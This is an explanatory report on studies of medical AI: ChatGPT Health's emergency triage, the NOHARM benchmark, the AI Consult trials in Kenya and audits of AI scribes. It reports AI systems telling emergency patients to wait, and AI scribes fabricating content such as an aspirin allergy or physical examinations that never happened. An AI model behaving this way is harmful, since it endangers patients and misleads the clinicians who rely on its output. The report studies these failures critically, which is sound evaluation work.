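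The answers behind the 50% do not clearly confirm the original finding. Two AI models gave each free-text answer a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring any "but if" that followed. Every emergency answer that they scored as under-triage got a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The next more urgent option is going to the emergency room now, so advice to be seen the same day has to go into one or the other. For the ketoacidosis patient without lab results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or if checking was impossible.

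In 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient would have to check or report. This is a kind of fallback, since it tells the patient when to stop relying on the first recommendation, and a single-letter answer has no room for it. But such advice protects only patients who have a glucose meter or can judge their own breathing, and who read the whole answer.

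The team acknowledges that each format produced a new answer, so the gap between 50% and 21% could reflect a change in the advice as well as a change in the scoring. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers as safe, but the team chose the sample to include hard cases and doesn't offer it as evidence of safety.

The same doctor disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency room immediately. If that view is right, 28 of the original 33 failures weren't failures. But the three doctors in the original study worked from published guidelines, and their ratings agreed closely across the vignettes. One doctor's disagreement is a good reason to get more opinions on the case, but not enough reason to discard it.

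On the baseline variants of all 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health's original answers were in the acceptable range 80.0% of the time, about the same as the six models. It missed one of the four baseline emergencies (25%), and Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this is the fair figure to compare with their own. But that figure makes the product look better than it is, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants, and the baseline happened to be the one it got right.

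Other models can be more sensitive than ChatGPT Health to a relative's reassurance. In a further check with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient described only by symptoms to the emergency room in all eight variants without the reassurance, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16 variants.

### The estimate and the decision

A chatbot can judge a patient's condition well and still give bad advice if it waits for too much certainty before recommending the emergency room. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate poor judgment of the condition from too high a threshold for acting by asking models for the probability of an emergency in one query and a decision in another.

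A threshold links them. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Suppose an unnecessary visit causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed emergency causes a loss of r units, counting both harm and money.

- Sending the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the visit is unnecessary with that probability.
- Not sending the patient has an expected cost of r × p.

Sending is better when r × p > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 1/6 (about 17%) if a miss is five times as bad, and 1/11 (about 9%) if it is ten times as bad.

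So a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency should go to the hospital if r is 10 but not if r is 5, and more medical knowledge won't settle which value of r is right. A threshold also makes the advice change abruptly, even though the estimated probability may rise gradually as a patient gets sicker. Two nearly identical patients on either side of the threshold get opposite advice.

For their main analysis, Yamin and colleagues used 576 of the original prompts, including the same 64 emergencies, and left out the 384 for which the doctors had accepted either C or D. The models were very good at discrimination, as defined earlier. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the chance that a model gave the emergency the higher probability was between 0.95 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so a hospital that wanted a 17% threshold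 couldn't simply apply it to the models' probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing each model's threshold using a sample of cases that local doctors have reviewed.

ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of patients without emergencies to the emergency room. Other models, given no instructions about priorities, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the patients without one. ChatGPT Health appears simply to have had a higher threshold for recommending the emergency room.

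But the comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT Health chose among four letters, including a plausible C, whereas Yamin and colleagues asked their models a yes-or-no question about going to the emergency room now. Given Fraile Navarro's results, that difference in format probably affected the answers.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. According to the original study's supplement, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, at the time of the test. When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Across the models, such instructions could raise detection to nearly 100%, but also increased false alarms.

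GPT-5.4 stayed close to the requested priorities even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models shifted toward them, but less than asked, and GPT-5-mini hardly responded with minimal reasoning.

A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. Lowering a threshold should catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms, yet GPT-5-mini improved without raising more false alarms. Its probability estimates also ranked the patients well enough to catch more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied a consistent threshold. They couldn't check, because OpenAI has not disclosed the product's hidden instructions and safeguards, and the January version is no longer publicly available.

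Yamin and colleagues inferred from the models' decisions how each model weighted the two errors by default, and the results ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. The tendency not to send people to the emergency room therefore seems to come more from the product's setup or the format of the original test than from the models themselves.

### OpenAI's response and later versions

OpenAI objected to the test soon after publication. Brianna Bower, a spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew that its design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." A spokesperson also said, according to Medical Economics, that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. (Mount Sinai's press release had put its users at about 40 million a day, which presumably counts everyone who asked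 any version of ChatGPT about health.)

The objection has some force. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient at least one direct question, and nobody was there to reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that the true failure rate is probably at least 52%, because real patients give messier information than a tidy vignette. They also told the reviewers that they hadn't tried any other wording of the prompt. Without that, or a test with real conversations, both their claim that 52% is a minimum and OpenAI's suggestion that the product does better in practice are only guesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the patient's replies are scripted in advance, and call it the most important experiment still missing.

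OpenAI has since replaced its models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports an evaluation in which doctors compared answers from the new GPT-5.5 Instant with answers from older models and from other doctors. The new model was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to refer patients to care. The evaluation was OpenAI's own and used different questions from the Mount Sinai study, and the announcement doesn't give an under-triage rate for emergencies. OpenAI opened the health service to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The Mount Sinai team has said it plans to test updated versions, but no one appears to have published a retest of the product on the original vignettes.

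### Knowledge, threshold or measurement

Lack of medical knowledge is the weakest explanation for the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health recognized ketoacidosis even in the answers where it failed to send the patient to the emergency room, and it correctly sent the same patient there in 27 of 32 responses. That record would be unlikely if, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested might be the case, it didn't know that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a similar test on psychiatric cases, also found a gap between recognizing danger and acting on it. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, often after correctly describing the patient's severe deterioration.

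The decision rule explains the individual errors better than ignorance does, although a single misplaced threshold would have made the product more consistent than it was. That is the more encouraging explanation, since a company can change an instruction much faster than it can train a new model. The company should be open about how it balances missed emergencies against false alarms. At the 28% false-alarm rate of the least selective model, a service that answered a million people without emergencies would send 280,000 of them to emergency rooms.

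The headline figure of 52% is mostly a result of how the study measured failure. Asthma cases made up half of the emergencies, and the response scale had no option for same-day care. The figure is not a failure rate for emergencies in general, and anyone deciding whether to rely on a health chatbot today should not use it as one. The evidence does support a narrower finding, that in January 2026, under exam conditions, ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma that seeing a doctor could wait a day or two, and occasionally said the same to a patient with ketoacidosis whose lab results were in the prompt.

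The finding about the crisis banner has held up best, mainly because neither reanalysis tested it. The banner is part of the product rather than the model's answer, so whether the scoring used letters or free text can't explain its absence. No reasonable weighing of risks would justify turning it off because a blood test came back normal.

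## AI advice on doctors' consultation questions

A patient using ChatGPT Health has to judge the answer alone, but when a doctor asks an AI system for advice, a trained person reads the answer before it affects the patient. Regulators are relying on that review. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules for AI tools that advise clinicians, as long as doctors can check the tools' reasoning. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that US states have also passed more than a dozen laws on AI in health care this year, most of which require a person to sign off before an AI-assisted decision reaches a patient.

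But doctors can correct only the mistakes they recognize. NOHARM, a benchmark from Stanford, Harvard and the research network ARISE, suggests that most serious mistakes in AI answers are omissions.

### How NOHARM scores an answer

A primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a specialist a written question, called an electronic consultation, and get written recommendations back. The July 2026 version of NOHARM uses 100 such questions from Stanford's health system, ten from each of ten specialties. The team altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, and specialists approved every case.

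The team then had eight language models propose good and bad actions an adviser might recommend for each case, such as ordering a particular blood test or sending the patient to the emergency room. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9.

- An action rated 7 or higher belongs in the answer. Leaving it out is an error of omission.
- An action rated 3 or lower does not belong there. Recommending it is an error of commission.
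- Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable, and neither choice counts as harmful.

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated an omitted action 9 or a recommended action 1, the most extreme ratings.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a reaction to an immunotherapy infusion that turned her skin blue and made her blood pressure unstable. She wanted to continue the drug, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised canceling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

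A language model scores each answer by matching it against the rated actions. It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but it often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it.

### What the answers left out

The team tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did best as a group.

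These omissions are silent failures, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has long studied diagnostic error, told Lazarus that they "need to be brought as close to zero as possible." (He also co-chairs a review program at Doximity, which makes one of the clinical tools.)

The team also scored an empty answer as a baseline for doing nothing. It recommends nothing harmful but omits everything necessary. It had a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, more than any AI system. Declining to answer is therefore not a safe fallback here unless someone else takes over the question.

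An empty answer can fail only by omission, so its 37% severe error rate means that about 63% of the cases contained no action that all three doctors considered vital. In those cases, no omission could count as severe. If about 80% of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed something vital in roughly half of the remaining cases. The best system did so in at most one in 13 of them.

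These figures don't measure harm to patients, because nobody treated a patient on this advice. A severe omission would hurt a patient only if the doctor took the answer as complete and didn't think of the missing step, and if the step mattered for that patient. If a test finds cancer in one patient out of 20, skipping it harms at most one in 20. Many of the omissions, counting mild ones, concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told.

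These figures also aren't failure rates for everyday questions. The team picked cases for their clinical significance, and a real specialist could check the patient's chart or ask for more information.

### The same case, slightly changed

For each of the 100 cases, specialists approved ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. This produced 1,000 variants. A dependable adviser would do equally well on every variant of a case, but the lowest score a system received on a case fell as the team tried more variants. The clinical tools held up better than the general models.

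Some of that decline is inevitable, because a language model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, and the lowest of eleven scores can't be higher than the lowest of the first two. But a doctor normally asks once and can't tell whether the answer is one of the system's worse ones.

Because the variants reword the same questions, they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. Here m is 11 and ρ is between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 answers provide about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent ones. The lowest severe-error rate, 2.9%, is therefore based on the equivalent of three to five failures.

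That is too few to pick a winner, and the clinical tools' severe-error rates did not differ significantly. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, still announced first place for his employer, and AMBOSS claimed it too. The head of OpenEvidence, a rival, complained to Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. The NOHARM team had re-tested one product at its maker's request, because the first test coincided with a system update, and published both results.

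Studies also disagree on whether clinical tools beat general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on another study this year, which found that general models did better. OpenEvidence objected that the models might have seen the test questions in training. NOHARM's developers kept 70% of their cases private to guard against this, and found no system that did suspiciously well on the public ones. The ranking can also depend on the prompt, because general models, unlike the clinical tools, gave their best answers only when told to be thorough.

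### When a doctor uses the advice

In April 2026 the NOHARM team ran a randomized study of what doctors do with such advice. The 101 participants were fully qualified US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each wrote assessments and plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources: internet searches and standard medical references, but no AI.
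- AI-assisted: a chat window with GPT-5.4.
- Any resource: whatever the doctor liked, including commercial AI tools.

The study used a crossover design, in which every doctor works under every condition, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. It produced 606 responses, 202 per condition.

The team scored the responses the same way as the AI systems' answers, using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a plan's recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of all appropriate actions that the plan includes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a plan with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72%. Actions with severe consequences count 24 times as much as those with mild ones.

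Doctors with AI assistance scored modestly higher than doctors with conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems working alone. In the chat transcripts, the team found many appropriate GPT-5.4 recommendations that doctors had left out of their plans. Many doctors hardly used the assistant, and those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case.

Suppose a case calls for ten actions. The AI lists nine of them, and the doctor thinks of seven, including the one the AI missed. If she adopts only one of the three suggestions she had overlooked, her plan contains eight actions, which is more than she would have listed alone but fewer than the AI listed. If she adopts all three, her plan is complete. The study found the same pattern. If the doctors had included every recommendation that GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have outscored both their own responses and the assistant's.

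This weakens the assumption that a reviewing doctor makes an AI system safer. Review works best against errors of commission, because a doctor can see a bad recommendation and remove it. To fix an omission, she has to add the missing advice from her own knowledge, and she may have asked the AI because she lacked that knowledge. She can also introduce new omissions by ignoring good advice, and a law that requires a doctor's signature doesn't prevent either problem.

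The result doesn't show that patients would be better off without the doctor. The participants wrote their plans for a study, and some may have left out steps they would take in practice, though the instructions asked for completeness. The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 missed. In a real clinic, someone still has to examine the patient and notice what to ask about.

Another AI model can do some of the reviewing. In a further test, answers improved more when models from different companies checked each other than when a model checked itself, although a weak final reviewer could make the result worse. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's point that backup programs help less when they share weaknesses.

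### AI Consult in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, the clinician decides first and the AI checks. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Because his heart rate was high, the software prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

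The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the medical record. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, it sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green check mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up signals a safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may overrule it.

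*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, then rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The absolute rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

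| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Approximate share of visits, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% and 49% |

These are worthwhile improvements, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Because the panel saw only the written record, some of the improvement could reflect better notes rather than better care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the panel could not tell an incomplete note from an incomplete interview.

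Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere.

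OpenAI had a stake in the result. It paid for the study, chose the doctors on the panel, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors.

### The later trial

Independent researchers had a larger role in a randomized trial that ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

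The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw counts because failures were slightly more common with AI before adjustment.

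The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. A co-author told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool, but the trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

The quality of the records improved again. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* had already found that models outscored clinicians on written cases in Kenya and Rwanda. There is fairly strong evidence that AI improves decisions as judged from records and written cases, but still none that it improves patients' health.

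### Where the benchmark and the clinics agree

In both settings, people did not make full use of good advice. The family doctors in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases, so many of those choices must have been to follow the advice only partly.

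In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians who could see red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts, compared with 40% in the group that couldn't. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain its weaker results.

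Clinicians don't reliably reject bad advice either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version that gave advice only on request. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. Penda's own audit of that version found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

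The AI's own failures in the clinics were also often omissions. Korom and colleagues examined 12 patient safety reports and found no case where the tool's advice created a new risk. But in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others, its alerts could probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or followed them. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen levels, died. At that stage of the rollout, red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

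An omission should do less damage when the AI checks a decision than when it supplies one. If AI Consult misses a problem, the patient gets the care the clinician had already planned, but a doctor who takes an AI's plan as complete may skip a step she would have thought of on her own. Some of that advantage could be lost if clinicians stop looking for problems when they see the green check mark. The panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, or would have been if the clinician had been able to see it.

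## AI scribes that write medical notes

The reviewers in Nairobi had to judge care from clinicians' notes. In many clinics, software called an AI scribe now listens to appointments and drafts these notes, which clinicians are supposed to check and sign. Other doctors may rely on a note years later, often with no other account of the visit.

Scribes have spread quickly. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Nearly 1,700 doctors answered the 2026 survey, according to Fierce Healthcare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and that a patient watchdog has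 found some of them getting drug names and diagnoses wrong.

### From conversation to signature

Errors can enter a note at any of four steps.

1. A microphone records the conversation. Anything nobody says aloud is missing from the start, such as a swollen ankle that the doctor sees but doesn't mention.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. Background noise, masks and similar-sounding drug names can all introduce a wrong detail.
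3. A language model turns the transcript into a note with the usual sections, such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan. It has to choose what to leave out, and it may fill a gap with invented content.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Any error she misses becomes part of the medical record.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and collected examples of errors. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably because the names sound alike. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. In a third, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but one scribe wrote that the patient was allergic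 to aspirin. A doctor who believed that might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

### How many drafts contain an error

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real appointments into scripts. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then checked the 44 draft notes the scribes produced. They found 127 errors across 31 of the drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

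The residents counted errors of any severity, including a draft that dwelt too long on steroid injections, so the 70% is higher than the rate of substantive failure. The figure is also dated, because the team submitted the paper in August 2024 and vendors update these products continually.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, got a much lower figure by rating errors on their potential harm. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at a California health system volunteered to try a scribe and rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The paper describes the other 94.7% as free from significant errors.

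That description is too favorable, because the errors rated 2 or 3 included recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, wrongly listing a patient as on methadone, and adding an instruction to increase a dose that contradicted the treatment plan. Any of these could change a later doctor's decision, so they are substantive failures too. Counting every error rated 3 or higher could raise the rate to as much as 15%. About 32% of the drafts had at least one error that the doctor considered more than negligible.

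Omissions were the most common problem the doctors reported, in 18% of drafts, followed by fabrications in 11.5%. The doctors may have missed some omissions because they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, without a transcript to compare it with.

### Ontario's two test recordings

The Canadian province of Ontario has approved 20 vendors from which health care providers can buy scribes. Before approving them, its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reports what those evaluators had found:

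- Nine of the 20 products fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These are counts of products, so they don't give a failure rate per note. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, the nine products fabricated content in between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes, or 23% to 45%. Two recordings are also far too few to represent ordinary practice. One hard-to-hear drug name could explain all 12 wrong drugs.

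On the other hand, the test may have made the products look better than they are. The vendors processed the recordings themselves, with no evaluator watching, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. However, they had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited.

These errors hardly affected which vendors Ontario approved. Note accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score for accuracy, so one could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified.

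Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, but said these would emphasize security and privacy and didn't mention accuracy. The auditor also wanted scribes to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note, which Ontario had not required. Supply Ontario promised to work with vendors to determine whether that was feasible. In its replies, it didn't mention retesting the 20 products it had already approved.

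### How the standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues measured how much an error rate depends on the instructions given to the reviewer. They work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but did not use its products in the study. They collected 565 notes that the three scribes wrote for 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. None of the consultations involved real patients, and the team wrote 40 of them.

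An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 that it rated important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then reviewed each one, with instructions to reject it if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 possible errors remained, in 177 notes (31.3% of all the notes). The models graded about three quarters of these as errors that could plausibly change a clinical action or affect safety.

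The team then had one of the same models review about a fifth of the notes again, containing 1,295 of the candidate errors, under an instruction that was more lenient about which errors to uphold. The model was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable point. With the model, evidence and settings unchanged, the share of candidate errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of these notes that failed rose from 28% under the original procedure to 97%. The choice of model also mattered, as the other company's model, working alone under the strict instruction, failed 55% of the notes.

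Reviewers can agree about what is in a note and still disagree about whether it needs fixing. If a note doesn't mention a vitamin supplement that the patient takes, one reviewer might argue that the omission doesn't matter, while another would want it added.

| Audit | Judge | What counted as an error | Share of notes with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | Anything wrong or missing | 70% |
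| Taylor and colleagues | Doctors rating their own drafts | Anything above negligible risk | 32% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Doctors rating their own drafts | Risk of serious harm | 5% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict | AI models | Anything they couldn't defend | 31% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient | One AI model | Anything worth correcting | 97% |

The audits also used different products and conversations, so the standard may not explain the whole spread. But Fox and colleagues show that the standard alone could produce a spread this large, much as the answer format changed the results of the triage tests. If one vendor reports an error rate of 5% and another reports 30%, a hospital can't tell which scribe is better unless both vendors counted errors the same way.

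The share of errors that are omissions also depends on the standard. Omissions made up only 23% of the errors in the strict count, far below the shares Biro and colleagues found. The lower share doesn't mean that scribes now leave out less, since the strict reviewers upheld 25% of suspected fabrications but only 6% of suspected omissions. They could check a fabrication against the transcript, but for an omission they had to judge whether the missing fact belonged in the note. They also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in a section where a doctor wouldn't look for it.

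Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked samples of the suggested errors without knowing how the models had classified them. They upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors. They also judged all 13 rejected errors to be real, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they accepted 45 of the 46 errors they were shown, so they may have been inclined to agree with any suggestion.

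The rate may be lower than 31.3% for a scribe connected to a hospital's records. The team gave the scribes no patient records, and many of the errors were invented names, sexes or dates. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

### Scribes against clinicians

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, but none of these audits counted those mistakes. In a US Veterans Health Administration study, Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes for quality without knowing who or what had written each one.

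The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' in all five cases. The largest difference was in a case of back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' averaged 20.3. HealthDay (2026) reports that the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider when recordings had background noise or speakers wore masks.

These scores measure the quality of a note, not how many notes contain a dangerous error. The clinicians also worked from recordings, outside a real clinic. The type of scale the raters used may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

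A smaller study used notes from real appointments and got the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair written by the scribe and the other by a clinician for the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes scored higher on thoroughness and organization but slightly lower on accuracy.

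*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from Suki's AI scribe with notes doctors wrote on the same 97 visits. Fox and colleagues report that raters found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the doctors', and that everyone who wrote the paper had ties to Suki. A scribe may write a fuller note than a busy clinician and still include more false statements, but the evidence is too thin to settle whether scribes make records more or less reliable overall.

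### What reaches the record

All of these studies looked at the scribes' drafts. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who led a 2025 test of five scribes, told The Hospitalist that there was no research on the edited notes that actually go into patients' charts. The number of errors that remain after editing can only be estimated.

If a clinician sees 20 patients a day and 5% of the drafts contain a significant error, she gets one such draft a day on average, and at least one on 64% of days (1 − 0.95²⁰). The example also assumes that she signs 15% of her notes unread, and that those are as likely to contain an error as the rest.

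- She signs three notes a day unread, with an average of 0.15 errors among them. That puts one error into the record about every seven working days, or 33 in a year of 220 working days.
- She reads the other 17, with an average of 0.85 errors among them. If she catches every error, none of these gets through. If she catches half, another 94 a year do.

In this example, unless she catches more than about 82% of the errors in the notes she reads, those notes add more errors to the record than the ones she skips. Making her better at spotting errors would help more than making her open every note.

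Nobody knows the real value of either number. The 15% comes from Taylor and colleagues, who found that doctors left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) unedited. A doctor may have read an unedited note and found nothing to fix, or may have reworded one section of a note without reading the others. The amount of editing varied widely between doctors, with one changing an average of 2% of the words and another changing 69%.

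Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in AI-written notes too. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor has to remember the conversation to notice one, which is harder if she has seen several other patients since.

Careful checking also uses up the time scribes are meant to save. GAO cites a study in which scribes saved clinicians two minutes per appointment, so spending two extra minutes checking each note would cancel the saving. Scribes may still be worth having for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout, although both still made clinically significant errors.

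Complaints from doctors are a poor substitute for an audit. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on a scribe used for 50,123 appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors sent written comments on only 467 appointments (0.93%). Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none and one sent 151. Medication errors were the largest category of safety concerns.

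If 5% of those notes had a significant error, that would be about 2,500 notes, so most of the errors would have gone unreported. Doctors may also correct an error without reporting it.

### Errors without a warning

Scribes seem to do worse as the work gets harder. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) found that noise, masks, extra speakers, small talk and complex conditions affected the accuracy of six products in Canada. But nobody appears to have tested the same conversation at several levels of noise, so it isn't clear whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

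There is better evidence that scribes make errors without warning. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes invented details when a recording was unclear. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar," the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, including one where the clinician had said an examination wasn't possible.

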